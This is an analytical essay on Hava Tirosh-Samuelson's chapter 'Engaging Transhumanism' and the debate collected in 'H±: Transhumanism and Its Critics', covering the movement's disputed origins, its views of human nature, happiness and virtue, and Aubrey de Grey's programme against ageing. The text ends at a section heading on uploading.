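# Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's "Engaging Transhumanism" and the debate in "H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics"

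## What is the chapter, and how did it come to be written?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, examines it in *Engaging Transhumanism* (2011), the opening essay of *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics*. She concludes that the project is misguided because transhumanists treat human beings as an engineer treats a machine, measure perfection by performance rather than moral integrity, and mistake a distant guiding ideal for something people can build. She welcomes any technology that relieves suffering, but objects to the hope of escaping ageing and death, which she counts among the things that give a human life its shape.

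Tirosh-Samuelson took a doctorate in Jewish philosophy and Kabbalah at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1978 and has written mainly about Jewish intellectual history before the modern period. Her earlier book *Happiness in Premodern Judaism* (2003) describes how Jewish thinkers adopted Greek ideas of happiness and gave them a religious meaning. She draws on that history for the standard by which she judges transhumanist ideas of happiness. *The Legacy of Hans Jonas* (2008), which she edited with Christian Wiese, concerns a German-Jewish philosopher who was an early critic of modern technology and its utopian promises. She takes a good part of her case for mortality from him. She came to transhumanism through a wider interest in science and religion, according to ASU News' *Beyond human*, and she holds a humanist view in which mind and body depend on each other.

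### The movement and its disputed origin

Transhumanists look forward to the posthuman, a being whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. "Transhuman" is a vaguer word, which Tirosh-Samuelson finds used in two ways. Some writers mean a person already on the way to becoming posthuman, altered by genetic engineering, drugs or a link between brain and computer. Others mean an ordinary person who supports steps toward a posthuman future. The abbreviation H+ stands for enhanced humanity, which explains the plus-or-minus sign in the book's title. Tirosh-Samuelson also borrows the theologian Philip Hefner's distinction between "upper-case" Transhumanism, with its scenarios of a transformed species, and the "lower-case" kind, the everyday use of biotechnology to improve body and mind. She directs most of her criticism at the upper-case kind.

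Her history begins with Julian Huxley (1887–1975), the British evolutionary biologist, who in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957) used the word "transhumanism" for a deliberate effort by humanity to go beyond itself. She groups Huxley with two friends, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, and calls the three the "prophets of transhumanism" for views they were already expressing in the 1920s. Huxley wanted people to plan their own evolution, partly through eugenics. Haldane also gave eugenics a large role in the ideal society, though he criticized eugenicists who knew too little about heredity. Bernal imagined science replacing religion as the dominant social force, chiefly by transforming the human brain. The Nazis' use of eugenics then discredited the idea of centrally planned human improvement, and on her account the optimism returned only in the 1960s, through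 science fiction writers such as Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov.

Tirosh-Samuelson then turns to people who called themselves transhumanists or came close to it. In the late 1960s the futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 after the year of his hundredth birthday, began to use the word "transhumans" for people whose behaviour helped bring a posthuman future nearer. In the 1980s the philosopher Max More developed such ideas into a doctrine. He called the goal extropy, roughly the intelligence, order and vitality of a living system or an organisation, and its drive to improve. The Extropian principles include perpetual progress, self-transformation, self-direction and an open society. Other ideas came from computer scientists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence within a century and that people would transfer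 their minds into them. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Tirosh-Samuelson puts its membership at about five thousand.

Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist artist and writer, disputed the opening of this story in her *Introduction to "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics"* (2009). She called the idea that the movement was Huxley's brainchild a "red herring". She wrote that it borrows the respectability of a famous name and obscures the late 1980s and early 1990s, when people actually established and spread transhumanism. Her own history of the word starts with Dante, who used the Italian verb *transumanare* for going outside the human condition. It continues through T. S. Eliot, the psychologist Abraham Maslow, FM-2030, and a Transhuman Statement she wrote in 1983, to a 1990 essay in which, she says, More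 developed the philosophy.

Vita-More was answering Tirosh-Samuelson's 2008 editorial, and her objection to it is fair. The editorial goes from Huxley almost directly to the present, without mentioning FM-2030 or More's part in founding the movement. The 2011 chapter repairs most of this, but it is weaker on one point than an earlier version of the same essay, *Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism* (2007). There Tirosh-Samuelson conceded that Huxley meant something "quite different" by "transhumanism" from what people mean by it now, and the chapter omits this concession. It should have stayed, because Huxley wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", while More looks forward to potentially immortal successors.

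The date of 1957 is wrong as well. Huxley sketched "Transhumanism" in February 1951 and used the sketch in a public lecture that year, as Ingrid Dunér shows in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025). The French article *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) also dates the lecture to 1951, and reports a suggestion that Huxley may have got the word from the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, who was writing about it in 1940. The reference site Critical Posthumanism calls the coinage contested and quotes a 1951 definition by Huxley, in which humanity attempts to overcome its limitations and arrive at "fuller fruition".

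Dunér nonetheless gives Tirosh-Samuelson some support. Her working hypothesis is that transhumanism began as Huxley's own vision and later became a shared one, and that a new version, "transhumanism 2.0", arose from the mid-1970s. If she is right, Vita-More can be correct about who built the movement even though its ideas come partly from Huxley. The starting point also matters to the argument, because a history that begins with Huxley puts eugenics and scientific planning at the root of transhumanism, while one that begins with More puts individual choice there.

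In this part of the chapter, Tirosh-Samuelson mistakenly writes that the "Church of Latter Day Saints" endorses transhumanism and has its own transhumanist variant. The group she has in mind is the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which declared in 2018 that it has no affiliation with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints or any other religious organisation. The association's *Frequently Asked Questions* also states that the Church "has no official position on transhumanism". The two memberships do overlap. At the end of 2010 the association had 120 members, and 77 per cent of them also belonged to the Church, according to its member survey released in 2011.

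The chapter's next sentence is correct in saying that the World Transhumanist Association accepted the Mormon group as an affiliate in 2006. The group's own notice, *Affiliation Renewed with Humanity+* (2010), confirms the date. Tirosh-Samuelson's 2007 essay mentioned the affiliation but not an endorsement, so the error came in during revision. The Mormon group argues that Mormon teaching suits transhumanism unusually well because it holds that God is physical and that human beings can grow into godhood. This is the argument of some believers and does not commit any church. It does complicate another of her claims, that transhumanism is a secular outlook, since 77 per cent of the group's members also described themselves as theists.

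### From a lecture to a book

The chapter grew out of "Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism", a project at Arizona State University that Tirosh-Samuelson directed until 2009. The Metanexus Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with questions where science, philosophy and religion meet, awarded the project a grant in 2006 as part of the Templeton Research Lectures. Tirosh-Samuelson also sat on the institute's academic board, and Metanexus later published both the magazine issues and the book, so the same institution funded the project and published the debate. The visiting fellows in the first year were Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who study the human mind as a product of evolution. In the second year they were Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, who work on technology and society. All four appear in the chapter as her allies.

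The earliest version is the 2007 essay, which she first gave as a lecture at a Metanexus conference at the University of Pennsylvania that June. Long stretches of the 2011 text appear there nearly word for word, including the passages on happiness, on the medieval philosopher Maimonides and on Jonas. For the book she added a fuller history of the 1920s, a section on technology and culture that relies on Allenby and Sarewitz, and closing pages on living, ageing and dying with dignity. She also softened her tone in places, calling the description of people as software "offensive" in 2007 but "quite problematic" in 2011. Her cuts included the view of Sander van der Leeuw, an anthropologist at her university, that humanity had already been through deeper revolutions than the one transhumanists foresee, such as the rise of towns. The book is poorer without this view, which was a useful corrective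 to the alarm in the rest of the essay.

A workshop at Arizona State came next, with papers by the philosopher Don Ihde, the social theorist Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the literary critic Katherine Hayles, the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering and the theologian Ted Peters. Tirosh-Samuelson dates it to 24–25 April 2007 in a note to the 2011 chapter, but the year should be 2008. She gives 2008 in the editorial she wrote within weeks of the event. Her 2007 essay, based on a lecture delivered that June, still lists the same five people as guests for the year ahead.

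Those five papers made up a special issue of *The Global Spiral*, the institute's online magazine, in June 2008. Tirosh-Samuelson edited it and wrote its introduction, *Engaging Transhumanism: The Meaning of Being Human* (2008), which is much shorter than the chapter and mostly summarises the other contributors. The book's introduction, *Humans Plus or Minus*, describes the issue as "uniformly critical" of transhumanism and says it "went viral". Transhumanists complained that the critics had misrepresented them, and Metanexus gave them their own issue in February 2009, with Vita-More as guest editor. It held ten replies, and seven of the ten authors belonged to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, according to the think tank's *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009).

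A German version of Tirosh-Samuelson's essay appeared before the English book. Coenen, Gammel and colleagues included it in a 2010 volume on the human enhancement debate as *Eine Auseinandersetzung mit dem Transhumanismus aus jüdischer Perspektive*, "an engagement with transhumanism from a Jewish perspective". The English title doesn't mention a Jewish perspective. Eva Žáčková, who reviewed the book in Czech, thought that readers who knew the German title might be surprised, because the historical part follows the usual sources and the Jewish perspective appears mainly in the section on transhumanism as eschatology, a teaching about the final state of humanity.

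The English titles are easy to confuse. Žáčková lists the chapter as "Engaging Transhumanism", on pages 19 to 52, and Kamil Szymański uses the same title in his Polish review, *Najgroźniejsza idea na świecie?* (2015). Metanexus posts the text on its website with the subtitle "A Critical Historical Perspective", which comes from the heading of the book's first part, "A Critical Historical Perspective on Transhumanism". That part contains only this chapter. "The Meaning of Being Human" is the subtitle of the 2008 editorial, not the chapter.

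Gregory Hansell and William Grassie edited the book, which has sixteen essays in four parts. Six essays by advocates, including Bostrom, Vita-More and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, follow Tirosh-Samuelson's chapter. The third part pairs essays by three critics with replies by three transhumanists. More answers Ihde, Russell Blackford answers Peters, and Michael LaTorra answers Pickering. The book ends with critical essays by Hayles, Dupuy and Grassie. The editors reprinted all five workshop papers and nine of the ten replies, leaving out only Amara Graps's piece on reproductive technology. They also partly reversed the original order, placing most of the advocates before most of the critics. Tirosh-Samuelson still comes first, so the reader's introduction to the movement is a history written by an opponent.

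### The five themes

Transhumanists do not agree among themselves, as Tirosh-Samuelson admits, so she needs some way to criticise them as a group. She picks out five themes that recur in their writing:

- human nature is still evolving, and people can reshape it
- biotechnology will carry physical and mental abilities beyond the ordinary human range
- happiness can be made to last indefinitely
- medicine can postpone ageing and death far beyond the present lifespan
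- humans and machines will fuse, which amounts in practice to immortality

In 2007 Tirosh-Samuelson had named only four themes. That essay had a section on ageing and death, but she did not include them in the list. She criticises the later themes more heavily, and she calls the last one, which includes the transfer of minds to computers, the most radical.

She also explains why a movement of a few thousand people merits this much attention. Transhumanism "as a socio-intellectual movement is marginal", she writes, but the discussion around it raises crucial questions about what it means to be human in a culture full of technology. Her own evidence suggests that the ideas are less marginal than the membership. A few pages earlier she reports that the transhumanist programme gets substantial funding and scientific legitimacy from the US National Science Foundation, and that the Pentagon's research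 agency DARPA takes a special interest in joining humans to machines. Žáčková noticed the same gap. Most of the movement's founders and leading figures were by then working at universities and research institutes, where hardly anyone still used the word "transhumanism" and people spoke of converging technologies or cognitive enhancement.

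## Does transhumanism misunderstand human nature and happiness?

The first of Tirosh-Samuelson's five themes is the claim that human nature is still evolving and open to redesign, which she treats as central to the debate. She takes the claim from Bostrom, who calls human nature "a work-in-progress, a half baked beginning" and hopes that people will use science and technology responsibly to become posthuman. She also quotes Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, who thinks people already "play god" in so many parts of life that they probably could not turn back. The political theorist Langdon Winner has objected that Stock confuses taking responsibility for a new species with accepting that it is inevitable.

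### An evolved mind

Many critics answer Bostrom and Stock by appealing to human dignity. Tirosh-Samuelson thinks evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind by the problems it evolved to solve, gives a more serious scientific defence of human nature. In the 2011 chapter, she starts from the psychologist Steven Pinker's definition of human nature as the mental and emotional faculties that all healthy people share. Cosmides and Tooby add that these faculties consist of specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular tasks. Scientists understand these mechanisms poorly, and Tooby thinks they do not yet even know what it is to have a thought. Anyone who redesigns the mind therefore cannot know what else will change. This is why Cosmides objects to germline engineering, which makes genetic changes that descendants inherit.

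Tooby separates an Enlightenment strand in transhumanism from a Romantic one. He has little objection to the Enlightenment strand, which is the use of science to improve the conditions of life. Farming, writing, calculus and antibiotics have already augmented everyone. He disagrees with transhumanists when they predict a dramatic change in the species itself.

Tirosh-Samuelson's argument is weak where she moves from what human nature is to what people may do with it. She writes that human nature is a product of long evolution and "therefore should not be tinkered with technologically". Cosmides and Tooby give her evidence that evolved mechanisms exist, but a mechanism can serve reproduction well and still be bad for the people who have it. Tooby himself offers infanticide as proof both that human nature is real and that natural selection has produced things people hate. A transhumanist could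 use the same example to argue for intervening.

Tirosh-Samuelson reports another objection, that if humanity evolved, there is no reason to freeze the process now and treat present behaviour as final. In a note she cites the philosopher David Buller, who argues in *Adapting Minds* (2005) that evolutionary psychologists who take evolution seriously must expect people to go on evolving. Buller also thinks the idea of human nature is confused, because nothing in evolutionary theory makes psychological adaptations the essence of being human. She answers that evolutionary psychologists accept slow change over very long periods but reject fast, deliberate redesign, which the transhumanist writer Simon Young calls "designer evolution".

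This answers the complaint about freezing evolution, but it doesn't address Buller's more basic doubt. It also makes human nature almost irrelevant to her argument. If the problem is that people would change something faster than they can understand it, the same worry applies to a river system or a currency.

Only a case for caution remains. It is strongest against germline changes, which pass to people who never agreed to them, and much weaker against a drug that a patient can stop taking. It also weakens as knowledge grows. Tooby wants scientists to map the mind's mechanisms before anyone embraces the transhumanist project, which implies that embracing it afterwards might be reasonable. More (2003) himself asks for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" in *Principles of Extropy*. He adds, writing about social institutions, that changes to complex systems bring unintended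 consequences. A brain is at least as hard to predict as an economy, and he gives no reason to exempt it.

Caution also favours leaving things alone only if doing so is safe. The philosopher Mark Walker argues that it is not in "Ship of Fools", one of the essays by advocates in *H±*. In the passage reprinted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he grants that creating posthumans may be very dangerous, but argues that a humans-only future will probably end in extinction. He expects biotechnology to give more and more people the means of mass killing, and thinks smarter and more virtuous beings could lead civilisation through the danger. Szymański reports that Walker compares such social experiments to Russian roulette and still recommends taking the risk. A critic in The New Atlantis calls the argument close to a tautology, because if the project delivers wiser and better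 beings, they will of course act more wisely and better. The criticism is fair, because the argument assumes that the project can deliver such beings, and Cosmides and Tooby doubt that anyone knows how.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, makes a more modest and stronger version of the point. He accepts that modifying a genome carries risks, but says parents must weigh them against the risks of leaving it unmodified, which include grave disease. Nature does not protect children from these. He also thinks that later generations, with better technology, could undo any changes they disliked. That is only a prediction, and it would not help people who had to live with a mistake before anyone could correct it. Still, he is right to compare the risks. The evolutionary argument places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to redesign the mind, but it does not show that nobody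 could meet it.

### What "enhanced" means, and who can have dignity

Tirosh-Samuelson also asks what it means for people to be "enhanced", and draws on Daniel Sarewitz, one of the fellows in her project. He points out that people always judge a new technology against the technology they already have, not against having none. Literacy is an unusual advantage in a society where few can read, but where nearly everyone can, employers expect it as a minimum and a person without it seems impaired. What counts as "above the normal range" therefore changes over time, and earlier inventions have helped to set that range.

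Sarewitz adds that each technology belongs to a larger system with its own irrationalities, and that solving one problem creates others. A drug that sharpens concentration might help one student in an exam. If most students took it, the pass mark could rise, and those who preferred to go without would fall behind. Sarewitz expects modest progress and wants more democratic control over it, so he doesn't conclude that people should give up on invention. In its review of the book he wrote with Braden Allenby, Christianity Today also argues that enhancement cannot settle people's disagreements about which future they want.

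His question is awkward for transhumanists who treat enhancement as just more of a good thing. It is just as awkward for Tirosh-Samuelson, because it leaves her no untouched human condition to defend. Bostrom exploits this second difficulty by listing reading, cities, telephones and hospital births. He suggests that a hunter-gatherer might already regard modern people as posthuman, though these changes have not cost anyone their dignity.

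Bostrom wrote the essay against "bioconservatives", as he and other transhumanists call people who resist using technology to alter human nature. One of them, the bioethicist Leon Kass, holds that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. Bostrom replies that cancer and dementia are natural, as are the human tendencies to murder, cheat and torture, so the fact that something is natural is no reason to keep it. This reply works equally well against the inference Tirosh-Samuelson draws with her "therefore".

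He then distinguishes dignity as moral status, an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as worthiness or excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both, since dignity depends on what a being is and can become, not on how it came into existence.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that the arrival of enhanced people would destroy the principle of equal dignity. Infants, disabled people or the unenhanced might then lose the moral status they have now. Bostrom replies that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. This history is weaker evidence than he supposes, because those groups already had the same capacities as the people who excluded them, whereas posthumans would have greater ones. His better argument is that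 modern laws already protect people of very unequal strength and intelligence from one another.

On excellence, Kass points to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants are drugged, contented and shallow. Bostrom agrees that they lack dignity but denies that they are posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds, leaving most of their capacities lower than ours. He takes the novel as a warning against governments that control reproduction, and wants individuals and parents to make these choices instead.

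In *Commentary on Bostrom*, the political scientist Charles Rubin (2009) criticizes this second meaning of dignity. Bostrom had borrowed it, in a later essay, from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, and Rubin thinks Kolnai would almost certainly have opposed transhumanism. Rubin holds that human excellence requires people to accept certain natural necessities, even some that they struggle against. Tirosh-Samuelson says much the same about ageing and death. But anyone who takes this view has to explain which natural necessities people should accept, because smallpox was once one too.

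Tirosh-Samuelson's chapter does not discuss Bostrom's essay, although both appear in the same book. The book's editors are closer to Bostrom than to her on this point. In their introduction for Metanexus, they write that a fixed human essence can no longer be the source of dignity and rights, and they ask what could replace it.

### Flourishing or feeling good

Tirosh-Samuelson's deeper objection is that transhumanists want these changes to bring happiness but have a poor idea of what happiness is. She supports this with a history of the idea. Aristotle called happiness eudaimonia, the flourishing of a whole life, and judged it by an objective standard rather than by feeling, so people can be mistaken about whether they are happy. The standard comes from the nature of the species, and because Aristotle thought reason distinguished human beings, he placed the highest happiness in knowing eternal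 truths. Jewish, then Muslim, and finally Christian thinkers adopted this account and gave it a religious meaning.

According to Tirosh-Samuelson, European thinkers began to identify happiness with feeling well in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made pleasure the only good and pain the only evil, so that a scientific calculation could replace religious guidance. This is hedonic happiness, meaning pleasant feeling and the absence of pain. She thinks capitalism then reduced happiness to possessions and quick gratification, and brain science reduced it further to something a pill might supply.

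Tirosh-Samuelson oversimplifies the history by leaving out John Stuart Mill, the best-known utilitarian after Bentham. Mill ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body and would have objected to happiness in a pill as much as she does. But flourishing does differ from feeling good, and she uses this difference to accuse transhumanists of ignoring virtue, reducing the person to brain states, and wanting to engineer away the anxiety and uncertainty that art and philosophy require.

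Tirosh-Samuelson mentions the brain implants that already treat Parkinson's disease, and expects later ones to induce or suppress particular emotions. To see why the contrast matters, suppose such an implant keeps a woman content for ten years, so that she isn't bothered as her friendships and judgement deteriorate. She stops seeing her friends, who eventually give up on her, and she lends money to people who cheat her and then trusts them again.

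If happiness is pleasant feeling, her life is going very well. Bentham could object to her friends' distress, but he would see nothing wrong with her own life as long as the implant kept working. Aristotle would deny that she is happy, because good judgement and friendship are part of happiness. Her contentment makes matters worse, since loneliness or regret might have prompted her to change.

A different implant might improve her judgement and leave her moods alone. She would notice that she had hurt a friend, feel ashamed and go to apologise. Her evening would be less pleasant, but her life would be better by Aristotle's standard. A transhumanist who wants this implant rather than constant pleasure is not open to the charge of hedonism. Tirosh-Samuelson could still say that virtue has to come from practice, as Aristotle thought, so a device cannot provide it. But the woman would still have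 to apologise herself, and few people would deny credit to someone whose judgement improved after treatment for depression.

Some transhumanists fit the charge better. David Pearce, for example, wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. *Is Humanity Accelerating Towards… Apocalypse?* (Pearce, 2012) opens by asking whether the future holds "a blissful, genetically preprogrammed paradise". Tirosh-Samuelson names him only as a founder of the World Transhumanist Association and never discusses this side of his work, though it would have been her best evidence. The philosopher Susan Levin has since made a similar criticism, and Smith College's *The Debate Over Transhumanism* reports her concern about removing the capacity for so-called negative emotions.

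The claim about art and philosophy needs more support than Tirosh-Samuelson gives it. Even if nobody could have written tragedies without knowing fear, it doesn't follow that more fear produces better tragedies, and severe anxiety stops many people from working at all. Bostrom speaks of giving people more control over their moods, which they could use to keep some anxiety as well as to remove it. But anxiety often makes people face a problem because they can't switch it off, and a person with perfect control might switch it off before finding out what it was warning them about.

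Her charge of reductionism is uneven too. She objects that transhumanists treat the mind as a computer, when the brain belongs to a whole organism with an immune system and a social setting. She gets some support from More, who describes feelings and intuitions as "unconscious information processing". But Tooby, whom she draws on a few pages earlier for her case about human nature, also calls the mind a computational structure, so she cannot treat that idea as a transhumanist mistake without losing part of that case. Bostrom says that what people are depends on their technological and social context as well as their DNA. Someone can also believe that every thought depends on the brain without believing that a good life is merely a pleasant brain state.

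### Virtue in More and Walker

Tirosh-Samuelson made her charge about virtue harsher as she revised. In her 2007 essay she wrote that transhumanists "do not take the notion of virtue seriously enough". By 2011 she wrote that their discourse "has no use for the concept of virtue", or for self-control and the formation of character. She admits that the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's statement of principles, does not discuss happiness directly, so she relies mainly on More's account of extropy. She quotes his remark that extropy stands for "all that contributes to our flourishing" and adds, "in other words, happiness". But she also uses "flourishing" to explain Aristotle's eudaimonia, so the passage is poor evidence that More means pleasure.

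The rest of *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998, the version she cites in her notes) is stronger evidence against her. More calls for continual moral as well as intellectual and physical self-improvement. He prefers "challenge over comfort", and says people need self-control, self-discipline and persistence to direct their own lives. He calls benevolence a virtue and connects it with patience and honesty. He also lists his own essay "Self-Ownership: A Core Transhuman Virtue". The woman with the first implant would fall short of nearly all his principles. Tirosh-Samuelson complains of "childish shallowness" and a cult of youth, but More himself dismisses freedom without responsibility as "an adolescent's demand for license".

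Other transhumanists might not share More's views. He does claim to speak for them to some extent, since in Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* he describes the principles as the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism, with elements that all its forms share. In any case, Tirosh-Samuelson relies mainly on him for the transhumanist view of happiness, and what he says about virtue counts against her argument.

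Her narrower charge, that transhumanists have not explained how the subjective and objective sides of happiness fit together, does hold for More. He tells people to determine their own values and purposes, whereas Aristotle thought some purposes were better than others whatever a person chose. More recommends benevolence partly because kind people tend to receive kindness in return, which is a sensible reason but not Aristotle's. He also lists neurochemical enhancement beside training in critical thinking, as though they were two means to the same end, and doesn't ask whether a character that someone builds by practice differs from one that a drug produces.

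Walker's essay is further evidence against the broad charge, though weaker than Szymański suggests. Szymański writes that Walker sees the change from human to posthuman more in terms of values and virtues than of alterations to the body. Walker does include becoming "more virtuous" among the aims of transhumanism, and writes that anyone who values intellectual, emotional and moral virtue has reason to want posthumans. According to IAI's *Mark Alan Walker*, he holds generally that people have a responsibility to perfect themselves in morality and virtue. But he also defines transhumanism as the use of technology to alter human biology, in which he thinks the virtues are deeply rooted. He then sets the argument from virtue aside and turns to extinction. He therefore uses the concept of virtue, but does not explain in the essay what virtue is or how a change in biology could produce it. The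 essay came out in the transhumanists' 2009 magazine issue, two years before Tirosh-Samuelson published the stronger wording.

The critic in The New Atlantis raises an objection to Walker that Tirosh-Samuelson could have used. People call certain traits virtues because of the kind of beings people are, and posthumans would be a different kind. Humans might understand posthuman kindness no better than a cat understands why its owner won't give it more food. This is a serious problem for Walker, who needs posthumans to be good by standards that people can recognise now. It is also a problem for Tirosh-Samuelson, because Aristotle measured flourishing by the nature of the species, and a changed species might flourish differently. She would need a reason to keep present human nature as the standard in order to condemn that life, and the evolutionary psychologists have given her only a reason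 to go slowly.

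## Why does she defend ageing, death and the body?

Tirosh-Samuelson has another reason for keeping human life roughly as it is. She thinks ageing and death help to make it worth living, and that people who try to escape them will lose more than they gain. She mainly criticises radical life extension, the aim of postponing ageing and death far beyond the present human lifespan. Her example is *Ending Aging* (2007), by the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey with Michael Rae. De Grey calls ageing a "deadly pandemic disease" and wants a "war on aging".

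### De Grey's repair programme

De Grey thinks of ageing as damage that builds up in cells and tissues as a side effect of normal metabolism. The body can tolerate a modest amount, but beyond a certain level people fall ill. He wants doctors to periodically remove the damage or make it harmless, and calls the plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS).

Tirosh-Samuelson says that she is not a specialist and cannot judge the science. De Grey divides ageing into seven classes of damage, according to his biography on Metanexus, but her summary in the 2011 chapter begins by mistakenly saying that he places the problem in mutations in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. *Seven Pillars of Senescence* (2005) quotes him as saying he stopped at seven because researchers had found no other major kind in two decades of improving analysis. Tirosh-Samuelson goes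 on to describe treatments for six of the seven classes, omitting only the replacement of lost cells. The treatments include backup copies of mitochondrial genes in the cell nucleus, vaccines against waste between cells, and enzymes from soil bacteria to digest waste inside cells.

She also leaves out the argument on which his hope of very long lives depends. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), an excerpt from the book, de Grey accepts that the earliest treatments will be imperfect and probably add only 30 to 50 years. Suppose a woman of 60 receives them in 2031 and becomes biologically 40. By 2051 she is 80, but biologically 60 again. The same treatments would now help her much less, because they cannot remove most of the damage that remains. But researchers have had twenty years to improve them. If the new versions are good enough, she becomes biologically 40 again,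 and researchers have another twenty years to make further improvements.

De Grey calls the necessary rate of progress "longevity escape velocity". He estimates that researchers would at first have to halve the irreparable damage every 40 years, and he expects many people now alive to reach the age of 1,000. His evidence is the history of technology. People failed to fly for centuries, but Concorde flew only 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The example is unfortunate, because airlines had retired Concorde four years before the book came out and had no supersonic successor.

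De Grey was more cautious in the 2009 exchange with the critics. His contribution, *SENS Declaration, Endorsed by 15 Prestigious Biomedical Experts*, describes a significant chance of postponing decline "by several years, if not more". In the book he had imagined success in mice by 2016. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything* he describes a target of twelve extra months for middle-aged mice that have about twelve left. His LEV Foundation reports in *Progress at LEVF* that it tried four treatments on 1,000 such mice between 2023 and 2025 and found that their effects added up. But Yabluchanskiy's *In Footsteps of Robust Mouse* (2026) reports no breakthrough in maximum lifespan, and a larger study is only at the pilot stage.

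### The vintage car

De Grey compares the body to a vintage car, which can run for a century with regular, expensive maintenance. Tirosh-Samuelson objects that he approaches ageing as an engineer fixing a mechanical fault, not as a physician who wants to heal. On her reading, he reduces people to physiological processes that are "entirely mechanistic, knowable, and controllable".

De Grey writes that "the body is a machine", but he calls it overoptimistic to expect car-like maintenance any time soon, because mechanics know a car in full detail and biologists are "profoundly ignorant" about even a mouse. He wants to clear away damage because nobody understands metabolism well enough to redesign it. This is close to the caution that Cosmides and Tooby recommend. Mechanical repair also doesn't commit anyone to a mechanical view of persons. A surgeon who replaces a hip treats the joint as a worn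 part, but doesn't have to see the patient as a machine.

Tirosh-Samuelson also doubts that ageing is a disease. She accepts that older people fall ill more easily, but says that all organisms age and die because they are alive. That is too strong, since some animals, such as the freshwater hydra, show no measurable ageing. Whether ageing is called a disease also matters less than she suggests. She calls research against Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "very beneficial". In a 2007 debate in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, de Grey argued that ageing is the root cause of such illnesses, so doctors cannot greatly postpone them without also lengthening life. People must then ask whether the harms of much longer lives would outweigh the relief of that suffering.

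His argument depends on his claims about biology, and he admits that most gerontologists do not expect to postpone ageing substantially within the lifetime of anyone now alive. But if he is right about the biology, Tirosh-Samuelson cannot accept the cures without the extra years. She would have to say how much dementia she would accept to keep lives at their present length.

### Does a life need its end?

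Her main reason for accepting ageing is what people learn from it. She writes that as people grow frail they gain compassion, acceptance and forgiveness, and that they choose more seriously because they know they will die. Some of this wisdom surely comes from having lived many years, and longer lives would supply more of it. Her argument therefore depends on the wisdom that comes from losing strength. People do gain some wisdom that way, but growing frail is a lot to ask of everyone in return for it, including those whose dementia takes away the wisdom they already had.

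The claim about death faces a stronger reply. The political scientist Diana Schaub, a critic of de Grey, pointed out in Cato Unbound that his patients would be ageless but still mortal. Accidents, murder and war would go on killing them. If these were the only causes of death and struck at a steady rate, so that people lived 1,000 years on average, about one person in ten would still die within the first century, and nobody would know in advance who. If awareness of death makes people choose well, ageless people would still have that awareness, and they would have more years to lose.

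Tirosh-Samuelson therefore has to defend a life that declines on a fairly predictable schedule, which is a narrower claim than a defence of mortality. She comes close to this when she says that God created people as finite beings whose life story "has a beginning, a middle, and an end". The bioethicist Daniel Callahan gave the idea some support in the same debate. Everyone considered it a tragedy when his child died a few months after birth, but nobody said the same when his mother died at 86 after a full life. People do feel this way, but what they count as a full life depends on how long people around them live. A society of 300-year-olds might mourn a woman of 86 as people now mourn someone who dies at 25. A story can also have a beginning, a middle and an end at any length, even the 969 years that Genesis gives Methuselah.

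Tirosh-Samuelson also asks what people would do with 150 or 500 years of life, and suggests more shopping, entertainment, war and boredom. She finds little reflection on purpose in transhumanist writing. The sociologist James Hughes (2007), himself a transhumanist, reported a survey in which 86 per cent of respondents drew their idea of life's meaning from "human responsibility and opportunity" and not from divine revelation, which answers her question only in very general terms.

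Tirosh-Samuelson herself raises the best objection to her question, which is that living may be a blessing that needs no further purpose. She calls the point "well taken", but answers that so many people already live without a purpose, and harm themselves and others out of emptiness, that nobody should want to prolong such lives indefinitely. But the remedy for an empty life is to help the person find a purpose. Doctors don't ask a 70-year-old with pneumonia what she intends to do with her next ten years before treating her, and Tirosh-Samuelson would not want them to.

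Tirosh-Samuelson's prediction of boredom is also only a guess. Schaub wondered whether anyone aged 370 would have the heart for a thirtieth dog, and the science writer Ronald Bailey replied that a thousand years would bring more satisfactions as well as more losses. Levin (2024), in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, follows Kant in holding that people can think about flourishing only within human experience, which has always included ageing. She uses this against transhumanists who are sure an ageless life would be better, but adds that nobody can be confident it would be worse. Levin probably goes too far, because people can reason fairly well about a healthy life of 150 years. But she is right about a life of 1,000 years, so Tirosh-Samuelson's forecast for a life that long is no more secure than de Grey's.

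Her remaining argument is religious. Tirosh-Samuelson calls the indefinite postponement of death "the highest form of human hubris", a rebellion against God. In an abstract posted by CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre, she says transhumanists misunderstand well-being because they reject the belief that God created human beings. She says people who know that God created them feel grateful for life and enjoy it more. This may be her most persuasive argument about ageing for readers who share that belief, but it gives others little reason to refuse treatment.

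### Uploading and the soul

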